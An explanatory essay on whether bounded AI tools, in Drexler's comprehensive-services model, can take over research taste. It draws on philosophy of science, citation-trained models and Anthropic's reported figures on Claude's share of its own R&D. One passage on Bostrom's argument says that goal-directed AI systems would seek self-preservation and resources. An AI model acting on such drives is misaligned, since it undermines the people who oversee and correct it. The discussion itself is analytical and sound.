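# Choosing research directions: can bounded AI tools supply research taste?

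## Bounded tools, agents and the stages of AI research

Research in artificial intelligence (AI) is the search for better ways to build AI systems, such as new training methods, model designs and tests. Much of the daily work is engineering, and AI systems already do a good deal of it, including writing code, launching experiments and collecting results. The rest is largely judgement. Somebody has to pick a research direction, meaning a question or approach that will take many experiments and may not pay off, and decide when to drop it.

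Researchers disagree about whether machines can take over that judgement, and what kind of machine it would take. One possibility is a set of limited tools that propose ideas, forecast results and rank candidates, each stopping when its task is done. The alternative is a single system that runs research much as a senior scientist does, pursuing a goal for months or years. The choice matters for safety as well as engineering, because many of the classic worries about advanced AI concern systems that pursue goals over long periods.

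### One project, from question to decision

In a hypothetical but ordinary project, a team trains language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn by predicting the next word in a large body of text. The team normally shuffles the text, so that textbooks, web pages and code arrive in random order. Someone wonders whether the order matters.

That is the choice of question, and it already involves a trade-off. Computing time used to study text order is unavailable for other projects the team could have chosen, such as filtering the text or working on the model's internal design.

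Next the team needs a hypothesis, a claim specific enough to be shown wrong. Here it might be that if the team saves carefully edited text for the last tenth of training, the finished model will answer science questions more accurately than one trained on the same text in shuffled order.

Designing the experiment mostly means deciding what to hold fixed. Both models need the same size, text and amount of computation. Teams commonly shrink the learning rate, which controls how far each training step adjusts the model, as training nears its end, so late text comes when the adjustments are small. An improvement could therefore come from the recency of the edited text or from the small adjustments. A careful design adds a pair of runs at a constant learning rate to distinguish the two. The team also repeats each run from several random starting points, because scores usually vary between runs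 of the same recipe.

Implementation is more routine. Someone rewrites the code that feeds text to the model and checks that both versions receive the same documents. Running the experiment means starting jobs on a cluster of processors, watching for crashes and restarting whatever fails.

The next stage is interpreting the results. Suppose the reordered text raises a small model's score on science questions by two percentage points and lowers its coding score by half a point, while a model ten times larger gains only one point on science. The effect may fade with size, the gap between two points and one may be noise, or the larger model may have already learned most of what the reordered text could teach it.

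The team must now decide whether to continue. It can pay for an even larger run, redesign the comparison, or abandon text order and free the machines for something else. A program can check whether the data-loading code delivers the right documents, but no comparable check exists for the decision to continue, which rests on what researchers call taste. Real projects also run these stages out of order, and an odd result at the end often sends everyone back to the design.

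### What counts as an agent

A bounded tool is an AI system that does a specified task with limited resources in limited time and then stops. Eric Drexler calls such systems "services" in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. According to Sotala (2020), researchers create one by defining a space of options to search, stating an objective, and using an optimisation technique to obtain a system that performs the task. In the text-order project, a program that takes the experimental design and returns working code within the hour is a bounded tool. So is a program that takes the early scores, estimates the gain at a larger size, and shuts down.

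An agent is a system that selects and carries out actions over time to bring about some outcome. Drexler (2018), in a talk also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, acknowledged that the word has no sharp definition, but he is inclined to call a system an agent if it is best thought of as directed toward goals, does some planning and interacts with the world. Tools and agents overlap. A self-driving car is an agent by this definition, but it is also a service because the trip ends. Sotala likewise counts episodic reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error over attempts with a fixed end, such as single games, as services.

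A general agent is an agent that can pursue open-ended goals across most domains and over long periods. Much of the confusion in this debate comes from conflating agents with general agents, and it helps to separate three properties that people have in mind when they say "agent".

Some people call a system independent when it acts without step-by-step approval. A self-driving car steers without its passenger approving each turn, and a coding tool may edit forty files and run the tests before anybody looks. This kind of independence can itself be risky, but it can end when the task ends.

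Others mean that a system pursues long-term goals. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a very wide range of final goals would give a capable system reasons to preserve itself, gather resources and improve its own abilities, because these help with almost any goal. Drexler accepts this reasoning but applies it only to final goals that are indefinite in scope and concern the indefinite future. A system whose only task is to translate one page in the next few seconds gains nothing by acquiring a data centre, however intelligent it is.

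The remaining property is competence across domains. A language model can summarise a contract, translate a poem and repair a program, but it need not do any of these until a user asks. Drexler also distinguishes learning from performance. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for already performing well. Humans combine the two abilities, but AI developers routinely separate them, and a released system can be fixed software that learns nothing while it works.

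A general agent has all three properties, while most AI systems have one or two. Choosing research directions seems to require breadth, because a sound decision about text order draws on statistics, the cost of hardware and what other teams have already tried. It doesn't seem to require long-term goals, since a person or a tool could judge that text order deserves three months of computing without wanting anything for itself from the result.

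### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently capable machine could design better machines, which would in turn design even better ones. He called this an "intelligence explosion". Later writers tended to picture it as one system rewriting itself. Drexler's model, comprehensive AI services (CAIS), still includes an intelligence explosion but doesn't require such a system. In his model, general intelligence is a growing collection of bounded services, including the service of developing new ones.

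Drexler's workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), present the argument as a chain of questions and answers. AI systems come from research and development, which is "a bunch of tasks to automate". Automating those tasks leads to recursive improvement of the technology, which leads to comprehensive services.

The first link depends on people being able to divide research into separate tasks. Drexler describes research and development as a transparent process with component tasks that anyone can inspect, rearrange and automate one at a time. The tasks are loosely coupled, and none requires universal competence. Designing a chip, writing a benchmark and searching for a better network design call for different skills, and a laboratory can automate one without changing the others. He grants that individual components may be opaque, as neural networks usually are, but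 people can still inspect how the components are arranged: what goes into each one, what comes out, and what resources it gets.

From there, Drexler argues that if advances in AI gradually automate and speed up every human task, they will do the same for the parts of AI research that people still do. The logic is valid, but anyone who doubts that AI will choose research questions well is doubting the assumption, and the argument gives no separate reason to accept it. Drexler also states that his model assumes nothing about the pace or sequence of automation, so machines could take over the coding in one decade and the choice of questions several decades later.

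Drexler did have evidence that parts of AI research were being automated. By 2017 researchers had built automated searches for network designs, for training rules and for hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) that people fix before training begins. In his 2018 talk Drexler recalled a senior person at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, telling him that hyperparameter selection would require human judgement. A DeepMind paper then showed a system outperforming people at it. The story is a good reason not to assume that any task will always require people. It is weaker evidence about whether AI can choose research directions, because hyperparameter selection comes with a score to improve and a list of settings to try.

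Drexler recognized this limit in the 2019 report. He wrote that automated search requires people to define the search space, the set of options it may choose from, and he expected new search spaces to "remain dependent on human insight for some time to come". In the text-order project, once somebody has made the switch to edited text a setting, a search tool can try switching for the last twentieth, tenth or fifth of training and report which works best. If the code always shuffles the text, the tool has no such setting to try. Drexler wrote this a month before OpenAI published GPT-2, an early language model, and well before such models could suggest new settings in plain English, so his caution needs testing against newer systems.

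### Improvement without a self-improving mind

If the reordering works, the team adds it to the laboratory's standard training recipe. The next models, including the one that writes experimental code, are then slightly better, and the next round of experiments goes slightly faster. The improved technology speeds up further improvement, although no system has modified itself. This is what Drexler means by recursive improvement of a technology base. Stable systems build other stable systems, and developers can test each one before releasing it. In his model, as in today's research community, there is no single place where "self"-improvement happens.

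A service that creates other services extends this to new abilities. Drexler takes general intelligence to require an open-ended capacity to develop new capabilities, and services can provide capabilities. An organisation that can produce a new service on request therefore has the generality that people expect from a general agent. He divides the work of creating a service into interpreting what the client wants, asking for clarification, suggesting implementations, building and testing, monitoring the deployed system, and upgrading it in response to feedback. Other services develop the services that do this work. Drexler calls this regress "loopy, not infinite", since the development tools help to build one another.

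He also sketches how requests might be routed among these services. Each service covers a region in a space of possible tasks and receives the requests that fall within it. A request that no service covers goes to a slower and more expensive layer, where development services try to build whatever is missing.

At the 2018 talk, a questioner asked at what point services with increasingly high-level goals become agents. Drexler answered that many services are already agents, but with bounded tasks and goals.

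### Translation as the model case

Drexler's favourite example is language translation. A translator does better work on chemistry textbooks if it knows chemistry, and on novels if it understands human motives. Perfect translation would draw on knowledge of practically everything. Yet the task stays small, because the system is a function that takes in text, returns it in another language, and then stops. Drexler does not regard such a system as an agent, even if it works at a superhuman level.

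As Drexler recounts, Google had trained a translation system on tens of millions of sentence pairs, and a single version of it handled twelve language pairs. That version encoded sentences with the same meaning in similar ways, whatever language they came from. The system had acquired something like a general representation of meaning, and it continued to translate. The training data, the objective and the limits on resources defined the task implicitly, so nobody had to write a formal definition of translation to keep the system on task.

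The translation example shows that broad knowledge does not bring long-term goals with it, which removes one common reason for thinking that a capable research tool must be a general agent. It shows less about research itself, because a translation request arrives complete, whereas the hard part of the text-order project was coming up with the request. Drexler himself calls the range of tasks that resemble translation in this respect "an open question".

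### One model, many services

Drexler revisited his report four years later in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He had expected specialised systems for specialised services, but a single large language model could translate, summarise, converse and write code, with prompts and further training to fit it to each role. He thought this supported the services model in one respect, because general ability made specialisation easier.

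But Drexler had also argued in the 2019 report that a general agent would be harder to build than a collection of services, because it would have to pack every function into one autonomous system. Language models showed how a single system can perform very broad functions, and he conceded that this "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his argument. General agents looked more accessible than he had thought, and he judged that somebody would probably build them even though services had reduced their value. He also observed that the same model can pursue a bounded goal or propose plans for world conquest, depending on the prompt. If that is right, nobody can distinguish a bounded tool from an agent by examining only the model. The bounds come from the task, resources, time limit and permissions it is given.

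### Who sets the work

That makes a great deal depend on whoever sets the bounds. Drexler distinguishes three roles for people in automated research. They can participate by doing some of the work themselves, guide it by setting objectives and assessing results, or monitor it for signs of trouble. Guidance and monitoring happen outside the fast inner loop of experiments, so he thinks people can keep doing both without slowing progress.

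But he also gives AI a role in directing research. Guidance can take the form of feedback that helps "R&D-management components allocate resources toward productive activities". For medical research, he lists project management and resource allocation among the tasks, notes that they require someone to assess competing proposals, and expects AI to be capable of automating managerial as well as technical work. He says less about choosing what to build in AI development. One heading lists "task selection" first among the development tasks, but the text under it starts with defining a system's function, which comes after that choice.

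Feedback is available only after a project has produced results. The team in the example had to commit its machines to text order before it had any results, and an organisation made of services would face that kind of commitment repeatedly, with far more possible projects than it could run. Something must act as the allocator, deciding which tools work on what, with how much computing power and for how long. The allocator could be a person, perhaps using a ranking tool. If it is another service, it needs a bounded task like the rest, and it is not obvious what that task would be.

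## What research taste is

An allocator choosing among projects before any has results must rely on research taste, the judgement that guides open-ended research decisions where no procedure gives the right answer. Taste is needed throughout a project, although people often describe it as a gift for picking problems. In the text-order project, somebody first had to decide that the order of the training text was worth asking about. Later, somebody has to decide whether to spend a week on the half-point drop in the coding score, which might be noise or the most interesting number in the results. Somebody also has to judge whether the findings are clean enough to publish and which to lead with.

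Strategic taste is judgement about which problem to work on, and tactical taste is judgement about how to study it, such as which experiment would distinguish two explanations or which odd result to follow up. Adding the pair of runs at a constant learning rate was a tactical choice, and would have been a good one even if text order had been a poor subject. The two draw on much of the same knowledge, so people who improve at one often improve at the other. They differ in practice because researchers usually discover the flaws in a badly designed experiment within days, but can take a year or more to realise that they chose a bad problem.

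### Four abilities

Strategic and tactical decisions both draw on four abilities, which a laboratory could in principle get from different people or different tools.

One part of research taste is generating options. Producing ideas is easy. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce joked that a physicist could blame a strange result on the conjunctions of the planets, or on a mystical word that the dowager empress of China happened to say a year earlier. It takes skill to produce ideas that deserve a second look, for example by noticing that the shuffle in the data-loading code is a choice someone could make differently.

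Research taste also includes forecasting whether an idea will work, here by estimating the chance that saving the edited text for last raises the science score at all. Judging whether success would matter is a separate ability. A small gain that appears at every model size may be worth much more than a two-point gain that disappears in larger models. Finally, somebody has to decide when to stop, by comparing another month of work on text order with other uses of the machines.

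Some researchers define taste more narrowly. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define it as the ability to judge and propose research ideas with potential for long-term impact, and they measure impact in citations. If c₁(p) is the number of citations that a paper p receives in its first year, c₂(p) the number in its second, and so on, its impact is the sum of the expected values:

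I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

A model judges well if it usually picks the paper with the larger I(p) when shown two from the same field and period. It proposes well if the ideas it generates have a high I(p) on average.

An advantage of this definition is that anyone can count citations. But it merges forecasting whether a method will work with judging whether a problem is important, because a paper whose method fails and a paper that solves a trivial problem can both receive few citations. A laboratory using this score could not tell which judgement its tool was bad at. The formula also omits a project's cost and when to abandon it, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that taste may include more than they measured, such as assessing whether an experimental design is feasible.

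### An oracle that predicts every experiment

Forecasting is only part of taste, though it is the easiest of the four abilities to mistake for the whole. In *The Theory of Everything*, the physicist Deutsch (1996) imagines that an extraterrestrial scientist gives humanity an oracle that predicts the outcome of any possible experiment but explains nothing. Given a spaceship's design and the details of a test flight, the oracle can predict how the ship will perform. It cannot design the ship or, if it predicts an explosion on takeoff, explain how to prevent one. Deutsch concludes that the oracle would replace experiments, but people would still have to come up with theories to know what to ask.

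If the text-order team had owned such an oracle but nobody had ever wondered about text order, nobody would have asked the question, even though the oracle could have settled it in a second. The oracle's predictions also wouldn't show which results matter. It would predict a gain of two points in science and a loss of half a point in coding, but not whether that trade is worth making.

Deutsch goes further and claims that nobody could begin to improve the spaceship without understanding how it was supposed to work. That seems too strong. A team with unlimited questions could vary the fuel pressure, ask about each version and keep whichever one flew, much as automated searches already do with learning rates. Given a list of variations to try and a score to maximise, the team could do a lot of useful research with the oracle. But somebody has to supply the list and the score, as with Drexler's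 search space.

### A system that imitates the field

If a system could reproduce exactly what a research field will do next year, it would include every question researchers will take up, every method they will try and every project they will drop. It would generate mostly sensible options and stop work when the field did. A laboratory that owned it would have a year's head start on everyone else.

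It would also repeat all of the field's mistakes a year early. If nobody studies text order next year because everyone's code shuffles by default, the system won't suggest it. It will also recommend a fashionable dead end as readily as a breakthrough. The system wouldn't help a laboratory with enough machines for five projects choose among the thousands that a large field will start next year. Adding the oracle would let the laboratory discard the projects that were going to fail, but the laboratory would still need to know which of the successes were worth having and what the whole field had overlooked.

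Researchers have built rough versions of the imitator. In *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, Sourati and Evans (2023) built a network that links scientists to the materials and properties in their papers, then took random walks through it. When many walks lead from a property to a material through people who know about either, some scientist is likely to try the combination soon. They applied the method to COVID-19, using literature from before the search for treatments began. Within twelve months, 36% to 38% of the therapies it selected had gone into clinical trials, against 10% for a method that used only the content of papers. But the test counted a therapy as a success if experts thought it worth a trial, whether or not it helped patients. The result is therefore good evidence that a model can predict what researchers will try, but much weaker evidence that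 it can identify the research most worth doing.

Sourati and Evans also tuned their method to look for plausible combinations that few scientists are in a position to imagine. The information scientist Don Swanson set the precedent. One body of research connected Raynaud's disorder, a circulation problem, with blood viscosity, and another showed that fish oil lowers viscosity. Swanson combined the two and proposed fish oil as a treatment, and experiments later supported him. A tool that perfectly imitated the researchers in either field would have missed the idea until someone happened to work in both.

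### Novelty and personal preference

Research taste takes more than originality, though Swanson's success might suggest otherwise. Original ideas are easy to produce if they don't have to be good. Deutsch gives the example of the theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold. It makes a testable prediction that nobody has tested, but researchers are right to ignore it because it doesn't explain how the cure would work. Some evidence suggests that AI systems also produce original ideas that aren't good. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with the work that human researchers later published. In blinded expert review, the proposals whose ideas no human paper shared did worst. Experts may undervalue ideas that their own field has missed, so the review doesn't show that all of those proposals were bad, but it does suggest that unfamiliarity is a poor sign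 of quality.

Taste also differs from what a researcher happens to enjoy. Tong and colleagues cite David Hume, who held that the shared verdict of qualified judges sets a standard, and Immanuel Kant, who described taste as a shared sense that takes into account how others might judge. Tong and colleagues treat citations as that kind of verdict. Citations match Hume's standard only loosely, because a citation count gives a careless reader's reference the same weight as a qualified judge's.

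Research taste, unlike pure preference, can eventually be checked against experimental results. If a researcher loves small, elegant experiments but those experiments keep failing to predict how larger models behave, choosing them is bad taste. Enthusiasm helps people persist through setbacks, but they tend to become confident in their intuitions well before those intuitions become accurate.

### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

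Knowing exactly how likely an idea is to be true would not settle whether to work on it. The philosopher Larry Laudan explained why in his 1977 book *Progress and Its Problems*, by separating two attitudes a scientist can take toward a theory. Accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, while pursuing it means spending effort to develop and test it, which requires no belief in it.

Nyrup's doctoral thesis at Durham University describes what prompted the distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it. Some readings of the history of science made scientists look irrational, because they sometimes took up theories that had less evidence than competing ones, or worked with several incompatible theories at once. Laudan answered that a scientist can accept the leading theory and still have good reasons to work on a rival. According to Whitt (1990), in *Theory Pursuit*, many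 chemists treated John Dalton's atomic theory this way for most of the nineteenth century, using it in their research while being reluctant or unwilling to accept it.

Nyrup also retells a case from particle physics. In the 1950s, certain decays puzzled physicists. The masses involved suggested that the products all came from the same particle, but the conservation of parity, roughly the rule that physics works the same way in a mirror, implied that they could not. At a conference in 1956, after physicists had proposed several explanations, the chair felt it was time to "close our minds", meaning to stop collecting ideas and think about how to test the ones they had. The following year, experiments showed that these interactions violate parity. The idea had been well worth testing, even though most physicists were surprised that it was true.

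Peirce had already explained how this can be rational. He thought choosing hypotheses was a question of economy, of how to add the most valuable knowledge with a given amount of money, time and energy. The likelihood that a hypothesis is true is only one consideration. Peirce said he would have no time for a man who claimed to turn lead into gold. But he also thought an improbable hypothesis sometimes deserves an early test, provided the test is quick, because refuting it clears the way for other work.

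Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, develop Peirce's idea into a general framework in which researchers should weigh a project's expected gain against its cost. The expected gain depends on how valuable the possible outcomes are and how likely the project is to reach them. As a made-up example, suppose a project on text order has a 60% chance of producing an improvement worth 1 unit, and a project on a new way of handling long documents has a 10% chance of producing one worth 10 units. The expected gains are 0.6 and 1.0, so if the projects cost the same, the long-document project is the better choice. If it costs twice as much, its expected gain per unit of cost is 0.5, compared with 0.6 for text order, so text order is better. A tool that only forecasts success ignores value and cost, so it would rank text order first in both cases and be right in the second only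 by coincidence.

Some projects are valuable whichever way they turn out. Duerr and Fischer mention the search for the Higgs boson, which physicists expected to be highly informative whether they found the particle or ruled it out. The text-order experiment is a weaker example, since a convincing negative result would reassure other teams that they can keep shuffling. By contrast, the philosopher Ernan McMullin observed that a well-established theory may offer little further work, because most of its promise has already been fulfilled.

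Laudan wanted a rule for these choices as well as a distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality* summarizes the rule as accepting the research tradition that has solved the most problems and pursuing the one that is currently solving them fastest. However, nobody has an agreed way to count problems. The motions of the planets could be one problem or eight, and the answer may depend on the research tradition. Von Eckardt (1990) made further criticisms of the rule for pursuit in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, with particular attention to the controversy over cognitive science. It is also hard to see how the rule could apply to a new idea, such as the one about text order when somebody first thinks of it, because it has not yet solved any problems.

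The distinction between acceptance and pursuit is still valid without the rule. Duerr and Fischer don't offer a replacement formula, and they say that weighing costs and benefits usually can't be reduced to a calculation. They rely on competent evaluators whose trade-offs in one case are consistent with their judgements in others, which is close to saying that the choice takes taste.

### How people acquire taste

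People learn taste mainly from the outcomes of their own decisions, and large decisions produce very few outcomes. Over ten years, a researcher who designs two experiments a week will see about a thousand results, while one who starts a new project every eight months will see fifteen. Each of those fifteen also depends on luck and on how well the team did the work, not only on the quality of the original choice. Strategic taste therefore usually develops much more slowly than tactical taste.

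Researchers can learn more from the few cases they have. A student can guess what a supervisor will advise before asking and, if the guess was wrong, work out why. This takes minutes and lets the student draw on how years of the supervisor's projects turned out. Writing down predictions before a project starts makes it harder to misremember them afterwards. Reading papers also helps, especially if the reader predicts the results before looking at them, but papers are a biased sample because most failures are never published.

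Taste is one of several things that make research productive. A group can raise its throughput, which is the number of experiments it runs. It can improve its modelling efficiency, which is how much general understanding it gets from each result. It can also improve its exploration quality by using taste and deliberate planning to choose more informative experiments. The text-order team could rent twice as many processors and hire an excellent statistician, and still learn little if it ran only comparisons that nobody needed.

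Some of what makes a good explorer carries over between fields, such as the habit of looking for an experiment that could prove a favourite idea wrong. A feel for which differences between two training runs are probably noise does not carry over to chemistry, and it can go out of date even within AI, where methods change quickly.

### Three ways for a machine to improve

An AI system that starts with weak taste could improve by getting more experience, learning more from each experience, or thinking for a very long time before each choice.

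More experience is the most straightforward option, and AI systems have an advantage because copies of a system can share everything any one of them observes. But learning which projects turn out well requires running many to the end, including bad ones, on the same computers the laboratory wants for its good projects.

Learning more from each outcome would avoid much of that expense. Machine learning has traditionally needed far more examples than people do, but larger models may be narrowing the gap, and language models can also pick up a pattern from a few examples in a prompt.

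Without any new data, a fast system could spend the equivalent of months considering every way an experiment might turn out and what the team would learn from each. This probably has sharply diminishing returns, because the system has to compare the imagined outcomes using the same weak taste it started with, and thinking alone cannot reveal how a large model responds to reordered text. The system might still catch many avoidable mistakes, such as a comparison that cannot distinguish between two explanations.

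None of these options requires the finished system to pursue goals for years. Drexler's separation of learning from performance also applies here. A ranking tool could learn from the outcomes of thousands of projects, then answer a question in a minute and stop. The deliberating system could stop after giving its recommendation. But somebody or something has to run the projects that supply the experience, so even a tool that runs only briefly may depend on an organisation that acts over long periods.

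### Learning from written records

The easiest experience to get is what other researchers have already written down, and Tong and colleagues tested how much language models can learn from it. From 2.1 million papers, they assembled about 720,000 pairs, each matching two papers from the same field and period, one with significantly more citations than the other. They trained language models to reason about the two titles and abstracts and pick the more cited paper, rewarding each correct answer. In the tests, every pair appeared twice with the order reversed, and an answer counted only if it was right both times, so a model guessing at random each time would score 25%.

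Their best model improved from 69.7% to 82.7%. It scored 83.1% on papers published in 2025, after the training data ended. Versions trained only on computer science also became better at judging mathematics and physics, which suggests that they had learned something more general than which computing topics are popular. The improvement persisted when the researchers matched pairs by author and institution, or by topic, so famous names and fashionable subjects don't fully explain it. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose model without this special training, scored 81.6% on the main test, so ordinary training on large amounts of text had apparently given it most of the same ability.

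These results are impressive for one part of taste, because they show that a model can learn a good deal from written records about what other researchers will value. The results are less informative about choosing a direction, because every paper in the test already existed. An abstract usually includes the findings, so the model never had to forecast whether the idea would work. For text order, the equivalent test would start after the team had finished its experiments and written up a two-point gain.

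Tong and colleagues then used a trained judge to teach a second model to propose ideas. Given a highly cited paper, the larger version of this model wrote follow-up ideas that a panel of three language models preferred to the original model's 81.5% of the time. With an untrained judge, the figure was 73.0%, so the citation data accounts for only a modest part of the improvement. Nobody carried out any of the proposed experiments.

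Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) found something similar in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*. They point out that developers usually train idea generators on qualities people can judge immediately, such as novelty, clarity and feasibility. They instead trained theirs on a model's predictions of citation impact, and it produced ideas with higher estimated impact than the versions without that training. The impact was again an estimate, and each request included a research goal, so somebody had already made the strategic choice.

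Deciding when to stop is the ability that published papers are least likely to teach. If the text-order team gives up after three months, it will probably publish nothing, and readers won't learn what the early results looked like or why the team lost confidence. The laboratory's experiment logs, planning documents and interviews with the people involved might show both, and could give a model examples of abandoned projects to learn from. But much of the reasoning behind such decisions is never written down, and companies have good commercial reasons to keep the rest private.

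## Whether choosing directions is the hardest part to delegate

AI researchers often say that choosing directions will be the hardest part of their work to hand over to machines. "Hardest" can mean several things here, and evidence for one meaning may not bear on the others.

People who call choosing directions the hardest part of research to delegate most often mean that AI systems currently do it worse than anything else in a project, so a better model could make the claim false.

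Someone might instead mean that choosing directions has the slowest feedback. A coding tool can test within seconds whether its program runs, but the text-order team needs months to find out whether text order was worth the computing time. A more capable model shortens that wait only if it can run the experiments faster or predict their results.

The results of choosing a direction could also be the hardest to check. Slow feedback and difficult checking often go together, but they are different problems. A bet on an election four years away is slow to settle but easy to check, because anyone can read the result in a newspaper. If the text-order team drops its project, nobody may ever learn whether that was a mistake, because nobody runs the experiments it gave up.

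Finally, choosing directions might be the hardest part to do without an agent. On this view, bounded tools can write the code and analyse the results, but only a system that pursues a goal over a long period can choose well. This is the claim that would count against Drexler's model. It doesn't follow from the others, because a tool that is slow and difficult to train can still stop after each answer.

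### What researchers expected in 2024

In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI. He asked them to describe their daily work and predict how much of it AI would take over in the next five years.

They described two kinds of planning. High-level planning covers project ideas and intuitions about which directions are promising, while detailed planning turns an idea into specific experiments that are ready to implement.

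All eight participants expected automation to concentrate on implementation rather than on creating hypotheses or analysing results, but they disagreed about how far it would go. Two predicted that agents would carry out whole experiments from a plain-language description, four expected better assistants but little full automation, and two expected only modest benefits. One participant considered a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper limit.

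The participants thought creating hypotheses would be hard to automate because it takes novel ideas and deep reasoning about how one decision affects the rest of a project. But Owen put analysing results in the same "harder to automate" category as high-level planning. By that grouping, interpreting the half-point drop in the coding score would have looked about as hard to automate as thinking of text order.

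Six of the eight stressed that planning and hypotheses are extremely important to a project, although they take little dedicated time. One explained that if you choose an unimportant topic, the rest of the project will be unimportant too. The number of hours automated is therefore a poor guide to how well tools can choose directions. If the text-order team spends two days choosing its question and three months on everything else, tools could take over more than 95% of the work without helping to choose the question.

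One participant doubted that researchers working on something new could hand over the coding at all. This person said that writing the code yourself shows you all the decisions you have to make, and that you need to remember them when something goes wrong. If that is right, researchers who delegate all their coding may get worse at choosing what to try next. But senior advisers and their juniors already divide planning between them, so some separation evidently works.

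Eight interviews can show what informed people believed, but not whether they were right. So far, the interviewees have been right that engineering would be automated first, though it happened faster than most of them expected.

### Anthropic's test of research judgement

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, draws on internal data about how the company uses its own Claude models. All of these figures are self-reported.

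Anthropic compares the work it gives Claude with the work it gives people at different career stages. A new employee gets a fully specified task, such as fixing a broken button. Someone with more experience gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. According to Anthropic, Claude can now find its own way to reach a given goal, but large gaps remain in its ability to choose goals.

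Claude has improved very quickly where the goal is fixed. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the program run faster while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic cautions that real training would speed up far less, because the figure depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

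Anthropic's most direct test of research judgement measured the choice of a single next step. The company went through sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked out 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. It showed various Claude models only the work before the detour and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's or the person's step was better. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the person 51% of the time. Mythos Preview, in April 2026, did so 64% of the time.

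These percentages don't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had gone astray. A footnote gives the result of a check on 127 other moments, when the person's next move was already strong. There the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Suppose that a share d of all decisions are detours and the rest are strong moves. The model's overall win rate is then roughly

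0.64d + 0.20(1 − d)

which is above 50% only if d is greater than about 0.68. So unless researchers go astray in more than two-thirds of their decisions, they would do better to follow their own judgement than the model's. The calculation is rough, since real decisions don't divide so neatly and the 20% seems to cover several models.

The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone because both models were tested on the same moments. But with only 129 moments, chance could account for about eight points either way in each figure. The judging is also a problem because nobody carried out the steps the models suggested. The judge knew how the person's choice had turned out but had to guess how the alternative would have, and a step that sounds sensible can easily look better than one known to have been a detour.

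Most of these were also tactical choices. A model could become excellent at deciding what to test next after a crash and still be unable to judge whether the crash is worth a month of work. Anthropic itself says people are still better at choosing which problems matter and recognising when an approach is a dead end.

Anthropic suggests that research taste may be like explaining why a joke is funny, which AI systems failed at for a time and then learned to do. It also says it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can produce it. The comparison is a good reason not to assume that machines will always lack taste. But choosing a research direction doesn't give the immediate feedback that explaining a joke does, since anyone can tell at once whether the explanation makes sense.

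### What it means for Claude to "lead" research

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and at least "collaborates" on more than 90%. These figures are also self-reported.

The levels come from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which breaks the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI has automated each.

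| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: not used | Adds nothing | Everything |
| 1: marginal | Helps occasionally with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text | Work much as before |
| 2: assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review all of it |
| 3: collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Make the decisions and put the pieces together |
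| 4: leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5: autonomous | Does the task from end to end | Little or nothing |

At the "leads" level, the work starts with a request, so somebody has usually already decided that it is worth doing. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the top level, at which the AI would identify a problem, determine what work the problem requires, develop and test a solution, and deploy it. Claude had not reached that level in any of the work Anthropic measured.

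The index could in principle also track the choice of directions. Epoch AI divided tasks that need taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, more finely than others because people disagree about how soon AI will do them. A laboratory could report the share of these tasks that Claude leads separately from the 26% figure, which combines them with all the other tasks.

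Anthropic's method for building the index adds to the uncertainty. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the company sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude then researched how people carry out the tasks and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude assigned the ratings. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective", and in Anthropic's index a Claude model was rating Claude's contribution. The sample may also miss work that leaves no written record, such as two senior researchers settling the next quarter's direction over lunch.

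OpenAI described a similar division of labour that month. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that by its own measurements it had reached an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but said that "people still set our research priorities". This doesn't show that its models would set them badly. A company might keep a decision for people because mistakes would have serious consequences, or because it wants to stay in control, even if a machine could decide just as well.

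Outsiders have had few chances to check any of this. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's policy research centre CSET, warns that public evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. In November 2026, however, the nonprofit METR published an assessment based on eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's data and staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Staff told METR that AI mostly helped human researchers and made few fully autonomous contributions.

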